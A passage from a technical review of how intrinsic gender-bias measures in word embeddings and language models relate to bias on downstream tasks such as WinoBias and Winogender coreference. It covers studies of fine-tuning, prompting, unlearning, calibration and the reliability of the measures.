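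They then looked for other words that indicate gender by selecting the 75 words that were closest to "he" or "she" in BERT's vectors and also occurred often in the biographies. Removing these words before fine-tuning reduced the difference in recall for every occupation. They got similar results when they chose the words by projecting word2vec vectors onto a gender direction, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Word embeddings were thus useful for finding bias in the fine-tuning data, even though removing bias from the embeddings themselves worked poorly.

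The paper reports its results only in charts, so it is hard to judge how much bias remained. It also contradicts itself on a central point. According to the abstract, small changes to the fine-tuning data have a significant effect on pretrained models, but the list of findings limits this effect to models without pretraining. The experiment with the 75 words supports the abstract's claim, but only for changes that remove the right words.

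Developers can't reduce bias by removing pronouns from coreference training data, because a system can't learn to resolve "she" from text that doesn't contain it. They can instead add a copy of the data with the genders swapped.

### Twenty-eight versions of seven models

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) compared 28 models, consisting of seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and the same seven debiased in three different ways. The tasks were predicting occupations from biographies, judging how similar two sentences are, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

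All three intrinsic measures count how often a model gives a stereotypical sentence a higher score than an anti-stereotypical one. The StereoSet score uses the probability of the words that differ between the two sentences, the CrowS-Pairs score uses the probability of the words they share, and AULA uses the probability of all the words, weighted by the model's attention to them. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In each cell, the first number uses the intrinsic score before fine-tuning and the second uses the score afterwards.

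| Task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53 / 0.38 | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.17 |

Only the values 0.53, 0.38 and 0.30 are statistically significant. A tau of 0.53 means the StereoSet score ordered about 77% of the pairs correctly, which is useful but leaves many mistakes. Measuring the models after fine-tuning helped in only three of nine cases. One likely reason for the weak results is that the tasks all measured gender bias, while StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also cover race and religion, and Kaneko and colleagues seem to have used the full sets.

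Debiasing lowered the intrinsic scores but often raised the bias on biographies and inference. Kaneko and colleagues also tracked two of the models through 5,500 steps of fine-tuning and found that task bias grew in both the original and the debiased versions. They concluded that the debiased models were relearning bias, which is plausible because male words outnumbered female ones in all three training sets. But a new classifier's initial predictions are guesses, so its errors are about the same for men and women and can only diverge as it learns the task. Task bias would therefore grow even if the debiased representations did not change.

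Kaneko and colleagues disagree with Jin and colleagues, who they say had argued from one model and two datasets that fine-tuning does not affect debiased models. Jin and colleagues did use one model, but they used six datasets and claimed only that the effects of debiasing partly persist after fine-tuning. Both results can be true, since the studies also used different methods. Jin and colleagues debiased RoBERTa while training it on a labelled task, whereas Kaneko and colleagues mostly continued pretraining on news commentary.

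### Nineteen models and the choice of words

Cao and colleagues compared 19 pretrained models without debiasing any of them. They measured each model's bias with CEAT and Kurita and colleagues' log-probability measure, then fine-tuned the model to detect toxic comments and hate speech. They also had the models complete sentences and rated the results for toxicity and sentiment. Each bias score was the variance across groups, such as women and men, so a positive correlation means that models with more unequal associations also tended to treat the groups more unequally on the task.

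Few of the correlations were both positive and significant. But CEAT had measured how strongly groups were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, while most of the task measures concerned toxicity. So Cao and colleagues repeated it with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words, chosen by hand from labelled comments. Each cell gives the correlation using the original words, then the correlation using the toxicity words.

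| Task measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment detection | −0.12 / 0.04 | −0.06 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.42 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 / 0.17 | −0.05 / 0.49 | 0.23 / 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 / −0.46 | 0.67 / −0.18 | −0.42 / 0.38 |

The rise from 0.21 to 0.91 supports Katô and Miyao's argument that an intrinsic measure needs words that fit the task. But it is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the models generated these texts without it. In the two tasks that involved fine-tuning, the gender correlations rose only to 0.04 and 0.17. The text generation results exclude seven models that were unsuitable for writing sentences, so the 0.91 was calculated from 12 models and may depend on one or two extreme ones.

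### Intrinsic measures that disagree with one another

Intrinsic measures of the same model often disagree, which is another reason not to expect them to correlate strongly with task bias. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) examined the template sentences into which researchers insert a word to get its contextual vector. These templates are supposed to contain no information about gender. Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten occupations, computed a version of WEAT for each, and checked whether different templates ranked the sets in the same way.

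Many templates gave bias scores that did not agree with each other. Inserting an occupation into "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" gave scores with a slight negative correlation, although the two templates contain the same words. Agreement improved when the scores were based on the vector of the occupation itself instead of a vector for the whole sentence. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since random sets from the same list of occupations probably differ little in bias. Even so, a researcher could get a different ranking by changing a detail that has no obvious connection with gender.

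Delobelle and colleagues also compared several intrinsic measures with bias on the biographies, and some correlated strongly. But they used only five models, and with five points a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant. They advised avoiding measures based on embeddings where possible and testing the task itself.

### Bias about people and performance for people

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argued that researchers should never have expected association bias to correlate with empirical fairness. They use "association bias" to mean differences in how a model represents words for different groups, so it concerns the people a text mentions. They use "empirical fairness" to mean that a system works equally well for users from those groups, who are the people writing or reading the text.

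One thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south. Each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word and never uses its own. People from the south, for instance, use "northern" negatively. A sentiment classifier learns to treat "northern" as negative, which is an association bias against northerners. Removing the association makes the classifier worse at understanding southerners without helping northerners, who never use the word.

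Debiasing a group's name would help the group's members only if they used the name more than other people do, or used it differently. Cabello and colleagues call the assumption that they do the in-group affinity assumption, and cite evidence against it. For example, names of male pop stars are among the best signs that a Chinese social media user is a young woman. Reducing association bias therefore need not improve fairness. "Independence" is a slightly misleading word for this, because debiasing can still change fairness, as in the example where it makes the system worse for southerners.

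They then tested the claim on 13 language models with three intrinsic measures of gender and occupations. To measure fairness, they gave each model sentences with a missing word and checked whether its guesses matched men's answers better than women's. One fairness measure was the difference between the two groups in how often the model's first guess matched the human answer. The other was the difference in mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores that are 1 if the human answer is the model's first guess, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on.

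Cabello and colleagues report the signs of the correlations but deliberately leave out their size, and conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated. Their published scores allow us to calculate Pearson's r. Here a positive value means that more biased models have larger gaps between men and women:

| Intrinsic measure | Gap in first guesses | Gap in reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability measure, ignoring its sign | −0.04 | 0.05 |
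| WEAT, words without context | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| WEAT, words in template sentences | −0.03 | −0.15 |

Five of the six values are close to zero, as expected. The other, 0.61, would be significant on its own, and Spearman's rho for the same pair is higher, at 0.71. One high value among six could be due to chance, but calling this measure "uncorrelated" is too strong.

None of this applies directly to WinoBias. Cabello and colleagues point out that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' coreference results concern sentences about women and men, while a test of fairness by their own definition would compare sentences written by women and men. The WinoBias gap measures how a system links words such as "she" and "nurse", regardless of who wrote them. A biased association between these words can therefore cause the gap without any in-group affinity.

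### What other tasks can tell us about coreference

The studies of biographies and toxic comments suggest that task bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for tasks other than classification, and coreference resolution is such a task because the system chooses among expressions in a text. But the coreference results are consistent with theirs. Adding a gender-swapped copy of OntoNotes to the training data removed most of the WinoBias gap with ELMo, and about two thirds of it with RoBERTa in Orgad and colleagues' experiments. In both cases, the researchers had not changed the pretrained model's own bias before training.

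The choice of pretrained model may still matter for coreference. OntoNotes is fairly small, so some of the WinoBias occupations may rarely occur in it with a pronoun. For these occupations, a system might rely on associations from pretraining, as RoBERTa did with "gay" after the relevant comments had been removed. Training a coreference system from random weights, or removing particular occupations from OntoNotes, would test this, but none of these studies did either.

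The weak correlations across models are harder to apply to coreference because Kaneko et al., Cao et al. and Delobelle et al. did not measure the WinoBias gap. Many of their intrinsic measures also used words or sentences that matched their tasks poorly. A well-matched measure might do better on WinoBias, as one did for static embeddings. But it would still have to predict what happens when fine-tuning changes the model, which was not an issue with frozen GloVe vectors.

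Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised compression in coreference resolution and lowered it on biographies, results that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar partly confirmed in 2025. A single score taken before fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to predict the bias in both tasks. Developers can avoid this particular difficulty by adapting a model through prompts, which leave its weights unchanged.

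## Large language models used through prompts

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, such as a question with instructions and a few worked examples. Adapting a model through prompts changes only this input and leaves the model's weights the same. There is no fine-tuning data to add or remove gender associations, and no new final layer that might learn to ignore them. A bias score taken from the model beforehand therefore still describes the model that answers the prompt, which removes one way for intrinsic and extrinsic measures to diverge.

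A model with fixed weights can be more biased in one prompt than in another because its internal vectors depend on all the text it receives. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models fill a blank with a male or female pronoun in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." For four of the models, the choices correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. The researchers then added a preceding sentence that used "his" or "her" for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic. Most of the correlations disappeared, and in most models the customer's pronoun now predicted the mechanic's better than the stereotype did.

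### The same sentences in two formats

Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, tested whether a model's bias carries over when users prompt it for coreference resolution. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, extended the work with more prompts and models. Both studies used Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, which are causal models that predict each word from the words before it. The main experiments used versions already trained to follow instructions.

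Mackraz and colleagues define the intrinsic task as the one a model was originally trained on, here predicting the next word. They give the model a WinoBias sentence as text to continue and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two occupations. For the extrinsic measure, the same model answers a multiple-choice question about the same sentence, with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options in random order. The prompt contains three worked examples in most experiments (few-shot) and none in the others (zero-shot).

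Both conditions use the same score, which Sivakumar and colleagues call occupation selection bias:

selection bias = % of sentences with a male pronoun where the model picks the occupation − % of sentences with a female pronoun where it does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" appears in 40 sentences with a male pronoun and in the same 40 with a female one. It is the correct answer in half of each set, so a perfect system would pick it 20 times in both and score 0. A model that picks "nurse" 12 times with male pronouns (30%) and 28 times with female ones (70%) scores 30 − 70 = −40. If it scores 50 for "carpenter", the average absolute score for the two occupations is 45. The aggregate selection bias is this average over all 40 occupations. Using absolute values keeps male and female leanings from cancelling out.

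This aggregate is close to the WinoBias gap. Take a model that always picks one of the two occupations and is correct in p% of the pro-stereotypical sentences and a% of the anti-stereotypical ones. For a male-typed occupation, the average results are:

picked with a male pronoun = (p + 100 − a) ÷ 2

picked with a female pronoun = (a + 100 − p) ÷ 2

selection bias = p − a

The published numbers fit. In the intrinsic condition, the smaller Llama model was correct in 94.4% of the pro-stereotypical and 66.8% of the anti-stereotypical Type 2 sentences, a gap of 27.6 points. Its aggregate selection bias on Type 2 was 27.7. The results can therefore be read much like those of earlier coreference systems:

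| Model | Intrinsic, Type 1 / Type 2 | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 / 27.7 | 48.7 / 7.3 | 45.9 / 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4 / 5.6 | 17.1 / 2.7 | 19.6 / 2.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 39.7 / 19.2 | 45.4 / 11.0 | 38.8 / 15.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.7 / 22.4 | unclear | 45.5 / 12.8 |

(Both papers print the same zero-shot scores for Mistral as for the smaller Llama model, which looks like a copying error. An appendix to the 2024 paper gives Mistral accuracies of 99.1% and 86.4%, so its Type 2 score was probably near 13.)

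The Type 1 scores are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues wrote Type 1 sentences so that their meaning determines who the pronoun refers to, but both papers call these sentences ambiguous, and one of the three worked examples is an ambiguous sentence with "Unknown" as its correct answer. A model that answered "Unknown" to every Type 1 sentence would have a selection bias of zero without resolving any pronouns. Such answers may partly explain the larger Llama model's lower Type 1 scores, and neither paper reports accuracy on Type 1.

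### Correlations of 0.94 and higher

To measure how much bias carries over, both teams paired each occupation's intrinsic score with its score after prompting and computed Pearson's r for each model. Five runs with 40 occupations gave 200 points per model, although the intrinsic scores were the same in every run. The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model, with or without worked examples. It was still at least 0.92 when Mackraz and colleagues told the models to be fair or to be sexist.

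These correlations compare occupations within one model. If a model links "carpenter" more strongly to men than it links "cook" when continuing a sentence, it will usually do the same when answering a question. The correlations don't measure how much bias remains, because shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves a correlation unchanged. In the smaller Llama model, zero-shot prompting reduced the Type 2 score by about three quarters, but the correlation over both sentence types was still 0.98.

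Part of the correlation also comes from the signs alone, because nearly all male-typed occupations have positive scores and nearly all female-typed ones have negative scores, both before and after prompting. Even if the sizes of the scores before and after prompting were unrelated, with a standard deviation half their average, Pearson's r would be about 0.8.

A developer choosing among models needs to know whether the model with the lowest intrinsic score will also be the least biased when prompted. Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Mistral and Falcon without instruction training, and the published averages for all six models allow a rough check. With three worked examples, Spearman's rho between intrinsic and prompted bias is only 0.03. Without examples, it is 0.7 for the five models with usable numbers. The larger Llama model was the least biased in every condition, but the order of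 the others changed. Mistral without instruction training had the highest intrinsic score (40.9) and the second-lowest few-shot score (23.5). Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but correlations of 0.94 within each model clearly don't guarantee that intrinsic scores will rank models correctly by prompted bias.

### A different meaning of "intrinsic"

Both papers contrast their results with earlier studies that found little connection between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. However, studies using WEAT tested whether the geometry of an embedding predicts the errors of a system built on it. In these two papers, the intrinsic and extrinsic measures both record which of two occupations a model picks for the same pronoun in the same sentence. Their agreement shows that the model's stereotypes are largely the same in two formats. The intrinsic condition used by Mackraz and colleagues is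 already a coreference test, since they report how often the model finds the correct referent in it.

Sivakumar and colleagues used a single score for both kinds of bias because earlier studies had used different measures, and that mismatch could have produced a weak correlation. This is a reasonable way to study prompting, but it leaves open whether the high correlation comes from the fixed weights or from the matched measures. They also compared the intrinsic scores of Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction training, which does change the weights. The correlation was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, which suggests that matching the measures matters a great deal.

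The change in meaning goes beyond these two papers. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, distinguish model-level measures, which use embeddings or word probabilities, from output-level measures, which use only the model's answers. They measure intrinsic bias at the output level by prompting a model for words it associates with other words, building a network from the answers and measuring how strongly concepts are connected in it. They do this because outsiders can't access the embeddings and probabilities of many large models. They also note that the studies that found weak correlations had used only model-level measures. An output-level measure may well predict behaviour better, since it samples behaviour directly, but its success is not evidence that embedding geometry predicts behaviour.

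The intrinsic score in the Apple experiments saves almost no work as a proxy for coreference bias. Computing it requires the WinoBias sentences and access to the model's word probabilities, and anyone who has both can also prompt the model with the coreference question and measure the gap directly.

### Debiasing prompts

Sivakumar and colleagues also tested whether prompts can reduce the bias. The table gives results for the smaller Llama model. Accuracy covers Type 2 sentences, while selection bias and the correlation with the intrinsic scores cover both types.

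| Prompt | Accuracy, pro / anti | Selection bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 98.4 / 91.5 | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Request to promote gender equality | 98.5 / 89.8 | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Explanation of stereotypes before answering | 98.4 / 89.6 | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders, then the original words | 91.4 / 89.3 | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Reversed stereotypes with "all" | 80.5 / 95.4 | 18.1 | −0.62 |
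| Reversed stereotypes with "most" | 95.4 / 96.6 | 9.3 | −0.47 |

Asking the model to be fair had little effect. Telling it to embrace misogyny also had a limited effect, raising selection bias only to 32.8. Asking it to reason step by step raised the bias to 34.4, although the appendix describes this kind of prompt as fairer than the others.

Two methods worked much better. One presents the question with neutral placeholders, then repeats it with the original words. The other begins the prompt with a claim that reverses the stereotype, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. Changing "most" to "all" partly replaced the original bias with its opposite, and the model became better at anti-stereotypical sentences than at pro-stereotypical ones.

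Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt consistently prevents bias from carrying over. They judge this mainly by the correlation, which can be misleading in both directions, so a developer who wants a less biased system should look at the size of the bias. In Falcon, the placeholder method lowered selection bias from 28.2 to 18.0, but the correlation fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. Accuracy also fell, from 93% to 77%. In the larger Llama model, reversed stereotypes with "all" changed the correlation from 0.94 to −0.80, which looks like a success, but selection bias almost tripled, from 9.9 to 29.0.

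They recommend building fairer pretrained models as the most direct solution, but say their correlations don't establish cause and effect. In a small experiment in their appendix, they did alter a model, Mistral. They identified attention heads (the components that control how much each word draws on the others) that responded differently to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pairs of pronoun and occupation. Replacing the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their average values reduced intrinsic selection bias from 34.1 to 27.0 and made the model more accurate. With 20 heads, the bias fell only to 31.0. They didn't report whether the altered model was also less biased when prompted.

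### Unlearning stereotypes before another task

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested such an effect on other tasks in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*. They reduced a stereotype in three language models and then used the models to make decisions about people. The numbers here come from a 2026 revision, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*.

Their intrinsic measure is the difference between the probabilities of two answers, such as "men" and "women", to questions like "Who are wealthy?" To reduce it, they trained the models further with a cost of four parts:

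cost = λ₁ × log P(stereotypical answer) − λ₂ × log P(opposite answer) + λ₃ × (P(stereotypical answer) − P(opposite answer))² + λ₄ × distance from the original model

The first two parts make the stereotypical answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely. The third is smallest when the two answers are equally likely, and the fourth preserves the model's other abilities. The third part matters most in practice. A standard unlearning method without it lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer in the Gemma model from 0.81 to 0, completely reversing the stereotype.

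The tasks were to predict whether a person is employed, earns more than $50,000 a year or has good credit. The researchers turned each table record into sentences such as "sex is male. age is 27." The next table shows results after they fine-tuned the models on each task. The last three columns give the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. In each cell, the first number is for the original model and the second is for the model after unlearning.

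| Model | Intrinsic gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 / 0.06 | 0.051 / 0.045 | 0.308 / 0.303 | 0.050 / 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.61 / 0.09 | 0.047 / 0.039 | 0.313 / 0.303 | 0.107 / 0.078 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.42 / 0.03 | 0.075 / 0.073 | 0.342 / 0.331 | 0.138 / 0.070 |

Eight of the nine differences shrank. Arzaghi and colleagues used a sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, and got a p-value of 0.019. This is some evidence that reducing an intrinsic bias can make later decisions more equal, even after fine-tuning. But the intrinsic gap fell by 85% or more in every model, while the difference in income predictions fell by only 2 to 3%. A logistic regression without a language model had a difference of 0.326 on the income data, so most of the difference in income predictions must come from the records. The credit results varied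 more, and in the Llama model the difference more than doubled.

The abstract of the 2025 version reports improvements of up to 82% in this measure. In the revised results, unlearning alone reduced the difference by at most about half. Combining it with a gender-swapped copy of the training data reduced the difference in employment predictions by about 80%, but only when the researchers kept the language model frozen and trained a logistic regression on its vectors. Arzaghi and colleagues say they haven't established a direct relationship between intrinsic scores and fairness in decisions. They tested only gender bias in records from tables, so their results don't show whether the same treatment would reduce the WinoBias gap.

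### Confidence behind a stereotypical choice

Selection bias measures only which occupation a model picks, so a model that prefers "nurse" with a probability of 51% gets the same score as one that prefers it with a probability of 99%. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma examined the probabilities themselves in *The Confidence Trap* (2026).

The study tested six open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters on Type 2 sentences from WinoBias. It replaced one of the two occupations in each sentence with "person" to avoid confusion between them, then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the male and female pronouns, given the preceding text. This reverses the usual task, since the model predicts the pronoun instead of deciding whom it refers to. Human annotators had labelled each sentence as stereotypically male or female. Accuracy in the paper means agreement with these labels, so a model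 with high accuracy follows human stereotypes closely.

The main measure is expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. One sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and computes:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

In an invented example, a model makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.9, and 75% of them match the labels. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6, and 60% of them match. The model's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

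Gemma 2 9B agreed with the human labels in 51% of the sentences, about what picking pronouns at random would give, but its calibration error was 0.07 for sentences with male labels and 0.90 for those with female labels. Errors this different arise if the model chooses the male pronoun almost every time with high confidence, so that it is nearly always right about the first group and nearly always wrong about the second. The other five models were also worse calibrated on sentences with female labels, with errors of 0.50 to 0.61, compared with 0.13 to 0.22 for male labels.

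A biased model can still have a low calibration error. A model that gave the stereotypical pronoun a probability of 99% in every sentence would match all the labels and have an error of only 0.01. Sabir and colleagues call GPT-J and Falcon3 the fairest models on WinoBias because the models' errors are low and similar for predictions of both pronouns, but these two models' predictions also matched the stereotypes most often. When the team adjusted GPT-J's probabilities to improve calibration, its rate of matching the stereotypes rose from 69% to 77%. The probabilities are most useful for finding a general preference for one gender, which the WinoBias gap can miss because it averages over both pronouns.

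### Internal representations and pronouns

The closest counterpart to the earlier work on embeddings would be a study that measures gender in the internal vectors of current language models and compares it with their coreference errors. Some recent experiments come close. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) disabled internal features that connect gender with professions in every other layer of a language model, then tested the model on Winogender, the 720 sentences that Rudinger and colleagues published at the same time as WinoBias. The model improved on the 240 sentences in which the pronoun goes against the occupation's majority gender, and it improved most when the researchers selected features by their estimated effect on the output. This suggests that such features contribute to stereotyped pronoun resolution, but it doesn't show that measuring them would predict how biased a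 model is.

Disabling parts of a model can also damage its use of pronouns. *GKnow* (2026) switched off gender-related neurons in the language model Olmo and examined its predictions where a stereotype suggests a particular pronoun. Personal pronouns became less likely, as intended, but unsuitable words such as verbs became more likely. A fall in stereotypical pronouns after such a change may therefore partly reflect worse grammar.

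Pearman, Osborne and colleagues trained probes on the internal vectors of three Qwen models while the models answered multiple-choice questions about stereotypes (*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, 2026). Most probes could predict whether the answer would be stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neither, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The paper concludes that bias remains in the representations even when reasoning makes the answers less biased. This is weak evidence, because a model computes its answer from these vectors, so a probe should be able to read the answer from them whether or not the model is biased. The questions also didn't test coreference.

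No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared a bias score computed from the internal representations of current models with those models' WinoBias gaps. Katô and Miyao could make this comparison for static embeddings because they produced 45 versions with different amounts of bias. A similar test for prompted models would need many versions of a recent open model. For each version, researchers would then compute an intrinsic score from the vectors of the WinoBias occupations and measure the WinoBias gap with several prompts.

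## How reliable the bias tests themselves are

A weak correlation between an intrinsic score and task bias may mean that the two are unrelated, or that one of them is hard to measure. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) suggested testing the reliability of extrinsic measures to help explain why they disagree with intrinsic ones.

A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when researchers repeat it, for example with other sentences of the same kind, and valid if it captures what its users want to know. WEAT with career and family words could give the same score every time and still fail to capture whatever makes a coreference system link "she" to "nurse".

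### How noise and similar systems lower a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

reliability = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of noise)

A formula by the psychologist Charles Spearman gives the effect of noise on a correlation, which psychologists call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

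Guey, Bougault and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.57 for a short version of WinoBias in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026). If an intrinsic score has a reliability of 0.80, even a perfect correlation between the two underlying biases would appear as only about 0.68, the square root of 0.57 × 0.80. A true correlation of 0.60 would appear as about 0.41, which is not significant with 20 models.

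The true correlation can also be estimated by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, but this estimate is unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, the true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72.

Reliability also depends on how much the systems differ. Suppose the noise in a WinoBias gap has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the systems' true gaps have a standard deviation of 6 points, reliability is 36 ÷ (36 + 9) = 0.80. If their true gaps have a standard deviation of only 2 points, reliability falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 9) = 0.31.

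A narrow range of intrinsic scores can lower the correlation even without noise. If the gap also depends on other things, such as the training text, these account for a larger share of its variation when the intrinsic scores vary less. A correlation of 0.80 falls to about 0.55 when the spread of the intrinsic scores halves. Studies of hiring tests have the same problem. Employers tend to hire people with high scores, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, and studies of employees underestimate how well the test predicts performance. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* notes that the underestimate grows as the range narrows.

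For the same reason, an effect can be easy to detect but useless for ranking. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words. Nearly everyone finds it harder to name blue ink when the word is "red", so even small studies detect the effect. But a second measurement often ranks the participants in a rather different order.

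In the earlier coreference experiments, Katô and Miyao found correlations of up to 0.91 between matched WEAT scores and the WinoBias gap. Noise can't raise a correlation on average, so by the same formula both measures must have had a reliability of roughly 0.83 (0.91 squared) or more across those 45 embeddings. WinoBias can therefore measure bias well when systems differ a lot. The systems in the series altered with the standard WEAT lists may have differed too little for it to do so.

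### Noise and word choice in WEAT

Random noise in WEAT seems to be a minor problem. Du and colleagues trained 32 versions of each embedding that differed only in the random seed, using two embedding methods and three collections of text. They scored words with 23 gender pairs, such as "father" and "mother". Most words scored consistently across the 32 versions. Most of the word lists from WEAT 6, 7 and 8 were also internally consistent, so a gender pair that gave "poetry" a more female score usually did the same for "drama". The exception was the maths words, which were consistent in embeddings trained on a science forum but not in those trained on a history forum.

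The scoring formula mattered more. Du and colleagues compared the difference in cosine similarity, which WEAT uses, with two alternatives. One projects a word's vector onto the difference between the two gender vectors, and the other counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. For most words, the three formulas ranked the gender pairs differently by score. But their scores for target words correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, which suggests that the formulas broadly agree on which words lean towards men or women.

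The choice of words can reverse the result of a bias test. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2, the maximum, in both cases, because with one word in each target list the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two words' scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the results highly significant, but the significance test means little here because two target words can be divided in only two ways. Results from lists of eight words are much less fragile, but *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that scores depend heavily on the pair of gender words used and on whether a word is singular or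 plural.

Word frequency can also shift a WEAT score. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a word as unbiased if its vector has the same dot product with "he" as with "she". WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides these products by the lengths of the vectors, and those lengths depend on how often the words occur. In an invented example where both products are 2 and the vectors for the neutral word, "he" and "she" have lengths of 2, 5 and 4, the similarity is 0.20 with "he" and 0.25 with "she", so the neutral word appears to lean female.

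Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies in most texts. Pronoun pairs often don't, and Katô and Miyao used pronouns in their matched test. But all their embeddings came from the same Wikipedia text, so the resulting shift in scores was probably similar for each. It would then have changed which embedding scored zero much more than it changed the ranking.

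These problems with words and frequency are systematic rather than random, so repeating WEAT with the same words would give nearly the same score. The attenuation formula therefore can't explain why WEAT 6, 7 and 8 failed to predict coreference bias, though the choice of unsuitable words might.

### Faults in Winogender

Coreference tests also have problems. In Winogender, the test by Rudinger and colleagues, each sentence has only one occupation from the labour statistics, plus a participant such as a passenger or a customer. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she" either "knew it was too late" or "was already dead". Each of the 60 occupations has two such endings, two versions of the participant (a specific one and "someone") and three pronouns ("he", "she" and "they"), which makes 720 sentences.

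Rudinger and colleagues had ten crowd workers identify whom the pronoun referred to in each sentence, and the majority gave the intended answer for all but two sentences. When the pronoun changed from male to female, the rule-based system changed its answer in 68% of the sentences, the statistical system in 28% and the neural system in 13%. Like Zhao and colleagues with WinoBias, Rudinger and colleagues caution that their test can show bias but can't prove its absence.

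*WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reports several faults in this widely used set. Of its 120 templates, 89 use a subject form such as "she", 27 a possessive such as "his" and only four an object form such as "him". Some pairs differ before the pronoun, so a system could use more than the ending to find the answer. The set also contains typing errors, and 17% of the templates need changes before they work with "they". Gautam and colleagues corrected these faults, expanded the set to 360 templates with equal numbers of the three forms, and included the newer pronoun "xe".

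The new set was harder for all nine systems tested, with F1 falling by 10 points on average. Object pronouns caused the most errors. A system's bias also depended on the pronoun's grammatical form. For SpanBERT-large, a language model trained for coreference, none of the occupations with a biased result for "she" had one for "her" as an object. This may be partly due to chance, because the set has only one pair of templates for each occupation and form. Still, a score that pools all the forms, as the Winogender and WinoBias scores do, may combine several different biases.

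Harmless changes to the wording also affect the results. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* tested five systems on Winogender and on seven altered versions of it, with added phrases such as "who just returned from the beach". It measured how often a system changed its answer when the pronoun's gender changed.

| Version | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
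| Original | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Clause after the participant | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| Adjective clause after the occupation | 4.9% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% | 9.8% |

(The main text of *The Tail Wagging the Dog* says that the adjectives made the large UnifiedQA model look less biased, but the detailed results show the opposite.)

SpanBERT and Longformer swap order between the first two rows, but the two larger UnifiedQA models were more biased than the other three systems in all eight versions. A small test can therefore distinguish systems whose levels of bias are far apart, even if it can't rank similar ones.

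### Doubts about WinoBias

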